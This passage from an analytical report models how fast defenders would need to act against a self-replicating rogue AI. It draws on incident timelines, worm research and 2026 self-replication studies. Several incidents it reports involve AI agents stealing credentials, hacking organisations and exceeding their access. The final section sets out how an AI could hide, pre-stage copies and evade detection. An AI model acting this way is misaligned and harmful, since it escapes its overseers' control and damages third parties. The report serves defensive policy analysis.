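At OpenAI, almost all the time passed before anyone decided to act. OpenAI first stopped a run 281.5 hours after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and 98% of that time had passed before the alert of 19 July. Counted from the first alert on 27 June, the delay was 22 days, mainly because people saw a warning and didn't grasp its importance. On either count, recognition appears to have been the slow part, so a faster off switch would not have fixed the delay.

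Authorisation was quick in July because each company controlled its own machines. It can take far longer when the government has to act on other people's computers. The botnet clean-ups came after weeks or years, although officials in those cases had less reason to hurry. The table separates the stages as far as the published times allow.

| Stage | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's agents regain internet access, until the alert that led staff to stop them | 11 days 12 hours |
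| Detection, authorisation and execution | First theft of Hugging Face's secrets, until the agents' last action there | 2 days 10 hours |
| Attribution | Hugging Face cuts the agents off, until it learns whose they were | About 7 days |
| Attribution | OpenAI's alert, until it connects its agents to Hugging Face | 12 to 36 hours |
| Authorisation and start of execution | OpenAI's alert, until it begins stopping test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
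| Execution | Anthropic receives the June 2026 order, until users lose both models | Less than 5 hours |
| Execution | OpenAI begins stopping test runs, until it shuts down the last known version of the models | About 10 days |
| Execution | A decision to stop a research job, until Control Room halts its output | Up to 35 seconds |

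## When would a delay decide the outcome?

Taking a week to decide could be disastrous if a rogue AI doubled its number of copies twice a day, but would matter little if doubling took ten days. A simple model shows when a delay would determine whether the effort to stop the AI succeeds.

### How long narrow measures would work

Suppose that an escape begins with *N*₀ copies and that the number doubles every *d* days. Until the AI runs short of hardware, the number of copies after *t* days is

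*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Let *N*∗ be the number beyond which narrow measures no longer suffice, because there are too many accounts to cancel and too many owners to telephone. The AI reaches that number at

*t*∗ = *d* × log₂(*N*∗/*N*₀)

Defenders have until *t*∗ to detect the AI, decide what to do and do it. Decision delay determines the outcome only if they detect the AI before *t*∗ but act after *t*∗.

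For example, if *N*∗ is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times *N*₀, the window closes after ten doublings. The table assumes that defenders detect the AI two days after it escapes and can act as soon as they decide.

| Doubling time | Window closes after | One-day decision (action on day 3) | One-week decision (action on day 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | Too late | Too late |
| 12 hours | 5 days | In time, with 64 times the original copies | Too late |
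| 10 days | 100 days | In time, with 1.2 times the original copies | In time, with 1.9 times the original copies |

The speed of the decision changes the result only in the middle row. In the first row, the window closes before anyone notices the AI, so faster decisions alone would not help. In the last row, officials could spend a week on the decision and still have about three months left.

The length of the delay decides the outcome only within a narrow range of doubling times. If the AI is detected on day two, deciding in one day instead of one week turns failure into success only if the doubling time is between about 7 and 22 hours. If it is detected on day ten, the range is about 26 to 41 hours.

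These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *N*∗, but one way to estimate it is to compare how fast copies appear with how fast defenders can delete them. *N* copies produce about 0.69 × *N*/*d* new ones a day. If defenders can delete 1,000 a day, they start to lose ground at about 14,400 copies when *d* is ten days, 720 when *d* is 12 hours, and 60 when *d* is one hour. Fast copying therefore hurts defenders in two ways, because the AI reaches any given number of copies sooner and defenders can handle fewer of them.

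The model leaves out how much hardware the AI can find and how many copies it needs to do harm, and either could matter more than the delay. If the AI can find hardware for only 500 copies and defenders can handle 720, no delay will let it spread beyond their capacity. But an AI might need only three copies to disable a hospital, and defenders would then have to act before it did so, even if it was spreading slowly.

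### What it would have taken to stop a worm

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, provide the best real evidence about this kind of race. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated similar outbreaks to find how quickly defenders would have had to react. Reaction time in the paper includes detecting the worm, spreading the news and switching on the defences, so it is close to response time as defined here.

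They used a standard model of infectious disease, in which the infected share of vulnerable machines, *i*, grows at the rate

d*i*/d*t* = *βi*(1 − *i*)

Here *β* is the rate at which an infected machine finds vulnerable ones. While *i* is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the infection grows exponentially, as in the simpler model above. Growth slows once most of the machines the worm finds are already infected.

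The team tested two defences and counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. To meet that standard, blacklisting, which blocks traffic from each infected machine once somebody has identified it, had to take effect within 20 minutes. Content filtering recognises the worm's code in network traffic and blocks every copy at once, so defenders had two hours.

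The 20-minute limit follows from the speed of the worm. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second, and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine took about 20 minutes to find a new victim. If defenders blocked each infected machine sooner than that, it would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out.

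Faster worms left much less time. Against one that tried 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes. These results also depend on every machine on the internet taking part in the defence. When Moore and colleagues assumed that only the 100 largest networks took part, the defence covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm that tried 100 addresses a second could still infect at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, however quickly the networks reacted.

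The Slammer worm spread so fast that no reform of emergency law would have let people stop it in time. After it appeared on 25 January 2003, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and more than 90% of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). *Inside the Slammer Worm*, also by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concluded that human response was ineffective.

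### How fast can an AI copy itself?

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. A capable AI model can take up more than 100 gigabytes, so it takes longer to copy, and the new copy also needs suitable chips to run on.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they passed many tests of the separate skills involved. A year later, models could complete the whole process under easy conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents the name of a server with a planted flaw. The agents had to find the flaw, steal a login, copy a model to the server and start it running.

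Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a server in another country, and the new copy attacked the next server. The chain reached three servers in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy could keep making another at that rate, ten doublings would take about nine hours.

Most attempts failed, however. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time, and a larger Qwen model only 6% of the time by the third server in a chain. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds, the number of copies doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + *p*) rounds of attempts. If each round took an hour, the number of copies would double in about 2.4 hours at the 33% rate and about 12 hours at the 6% rate.

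Even this is probably too fast for the open internet, because the agents did not have to look for targets. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers with suitable chips that the agent can reach and break into. But success rates are rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy of a Qwen model in 6% of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later and since superseded, did so in 81%.

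A test in which the AI had to choose its own targets was much slower. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built around an open-weight model and released 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The worm took about five days to reach half of them. Going from one machine to half the network is about four doublings, so the average doubling time was roughly 30 hours.

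But the worm's growth was roughly linear at first, not exponential, and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. At a steady 3.3 machines a day, reaching 1,024 copies would take about ten months, instead of about 12 days if the number had kept doubling every 30 hours. The small network may partly explain the slow growth, since the copies divided the targets among themselves and soon had few left. A larger network might allow faster growth, but better defenses would slow it. Every machine in the test had a planted flaw, and none ran antivirus software.

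The newest published tests, from October 2026, involve much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They warn that such a system could not be shut off from any central point, but they expect it to spread slowly, with a "doubling time of days".

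Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reports that the Anthropic team ran a model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. In a separate test, the larger model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. The devices had an access port that required no password, so the researchers acknowledge that the results are an upper bound. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication.

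Together, the tests suggest doubling times from a few hours to several days, though both ends of that range are very uncertain. The range includes the 12 hours used in the worked example, but also values at which a week's delay would make no difference. Officials could not tell from this evidence which case they would face.

### Large files, but no fixed method

An AI's size should make it easier to notice than a worm. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and network scanning among the signs. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, doubts that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate itself, because of the resources it would need. This is a strong reason to doubt that the largest models could replicate, but a weaker one for a model that fits on a single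 chip.

The signs are also less distinctive in the places most useful to a rogue AI, such as AI companies, which routinely move huge files and start new models. The agents in the Palisade Research test (Air et al.) also varied how they transferred the files, so no single pattern would catch every transfer.

A rogue AI's ability to adapt could take away much of the time that its size gives defenders. Defenders can stop a traditional worm from spreading by patching the flaw it exploits, but an AI can look for another flaw. Guan and colleagues' worm used public security notices to exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. It could also reinfect machines that defenders had cleaned.

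In *Internet Quarantine*, content filtering gave defenders two hours to respond to Code-Red, compared with 20 minutes for blacklisting, because every copy of the worm looked alike. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm kept changing its form, defenders might need a separate signature for each infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than blacklisting. An AI that devised a new attack for each target could have the same effect.

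Some defences work regardless of the method of attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that dividing up networks, isolating machines, revoking credentials and patching would still interrupt the Toronto worm's spread. It also considers the experiment better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can hide. The researchers who built the worm deliberately gave it no way to hide, so the test does not show how long a stealthy version would go unnoticed.

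Slowing the AI would help defenders more than increasing the number of copies they can handle. In the worked example with a 12-hour doubling time, doubling *N*∗ extends the window by only 12 hours, while halving the AI's speed extends it by five days. One proposed defense against worms was to limit how often each computer could contact new machines, which Moore and colleagues say could slow the spread by up to a factor of ten. An AI makes fewer connections, so it might work better to delay very large file transfers, or rentals of advanced chips by new customers. Either delay would inconvenience legitimate users, but much less than a shutdown would.

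### When is it worth waiting?

The break-even rule for drastic measures assumes that officials must decide now. Often they could wait a day and learn whether the alarm is real, which might spare them an unnecessary shutdown. But while they wait, the AI may spread further and become harder to stop.

In the earlier example, a $5 billion measure would avert half of a $100 billion loss. If there is a 20% chance that the threat is real, the rule favours acting, because the probability is above the 10% threshold. But if a day's investigation would show whether the threat is real, waiting has an 80% chance of saving $5 billion, an expected saving of $4 billion.

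Each percentage point of effectiveness the measure lost during that day would cost $1 billion if the threat were real, or $200 million on average. The $4 billion saving would offset a loss of 20 points, so officials should wait if the measure would still avert more than 30% of the loss tomorrow. If the chance of a real threat were 60%, the expected saving would be only $2 billion, and officials should wait only if the measure would still avert more than about 47%.

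The doubling time, *d*, largely determines how much less effective the measure would be after a day's delay. If *d* is ten days, the number of copies grows by about 7% in a day, and the measure will probably work almost as well tomorrow. If *d* is 12 hours, the number quadruples in a day. If *d* is one hour, the AI would probably run out of hardware before the investigation ended.

Waiting becomes especially dangerous near *t*∗, when one more day could make narrow measures stop working altogether. Officials would not know exactly when *t*∗ was, and an average estimate could mislead them. In the Code-Red simulations, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but at least 80% in the fastest 5% of outbreaks. Counting copies would not reliably show how fast the AI was spreading either. If investigators found ten copies on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, the number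 of copies might have doubled twice, or the investigators might have become better at finding them.

Officials can reduce the harm from waiting by first taking a reversible measure, such as disconnecting a suspicious machine from the network. They still need some care, because Moore and colleagues warn that blacklisting can cut off healthy machines if the detection system makes mistakes. But a wrongly disconnected server can be back online within the hour, so a false alarm does far less harm than shutting down a cloud region.

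Waiting also has no value if people misread what they find, as OpenAI's staff did with their first alert in June.

### An AI that stays quiet until it is ready

In the worked example, the AI starts copying itself as soon as it escapes, and defenders soon notice. A patient AI might first search for vulnerable servers with suitable chips and keep a list, which would remove what Air and colleagues consider the main bottleneck. Researchers had already imagined "flash worms" that carried a complete list of targets. Moore and colleagues cite rough estimates that one could spread further than Code-Red in a few minutes or less.

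The AI could also prepare so that it starts with more copies. If it secretly set up 32 copies before it began to spread openly, it would need only five more doublings to reach 1,024. With a 12-hour doubling time, defenders would have two and a half days from the start of the open spread instead of five.

The AI could also spread slowly and hide, but this is risky because the copies exist for longer, giving people more chances to notice them. Growing from one copy to 1,024 takes about 740 copy-days (one copy running for one day) if *d* is 12 hours, but about 14,800 if *d* is ten days. If each copy had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of exposure each day, the fast AI would have a 48% chance of reaching 1,024 copies unnoticed, and the slow one would have almost no chance.

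The slow strategy works if the copies are very hard to spot. With a one-in-100,000 daily chance of exposure, the slow AI would stay hidden about 86% of the time. Even exposure might not stop the AI, because whoever found a copy might mistake it for the work of an ordinary human hacker and tell nobody else.

Recent incidents suggest that hiding for a long time is possible. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and OpenAI took more than eleven days to recognise what its own agents were doing. If detection takes ten days, a ten-doubling window closes first whenever *d* is less than a day. If *d* were 12 hours, the window would have closed five days before anyone noticed, and deciding in an hour instead of a week would make no difference. Cutting detection from ten days to two would leave three days to decide and act.

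Once narrow measures were no longer enough to stop the AI, getting authority faster would still limit the damage, since defenders would have fewer copies to clean up and might need less drastic measures. But it could not make up for missing the earlier chance to stop the AI.

Detection can take much longer than ten days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as early as April. None of the organisations had noticed, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own*. The models were not spreading copies of themselves, but if they had been, the number of copies could have doubled ten times in three months if each doubling took less than about nine days.

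OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs, which is how it found the break-ins. Prompt disclosure by one company can therefore help another detect break-ins sooner, which extra legal authority would not do.
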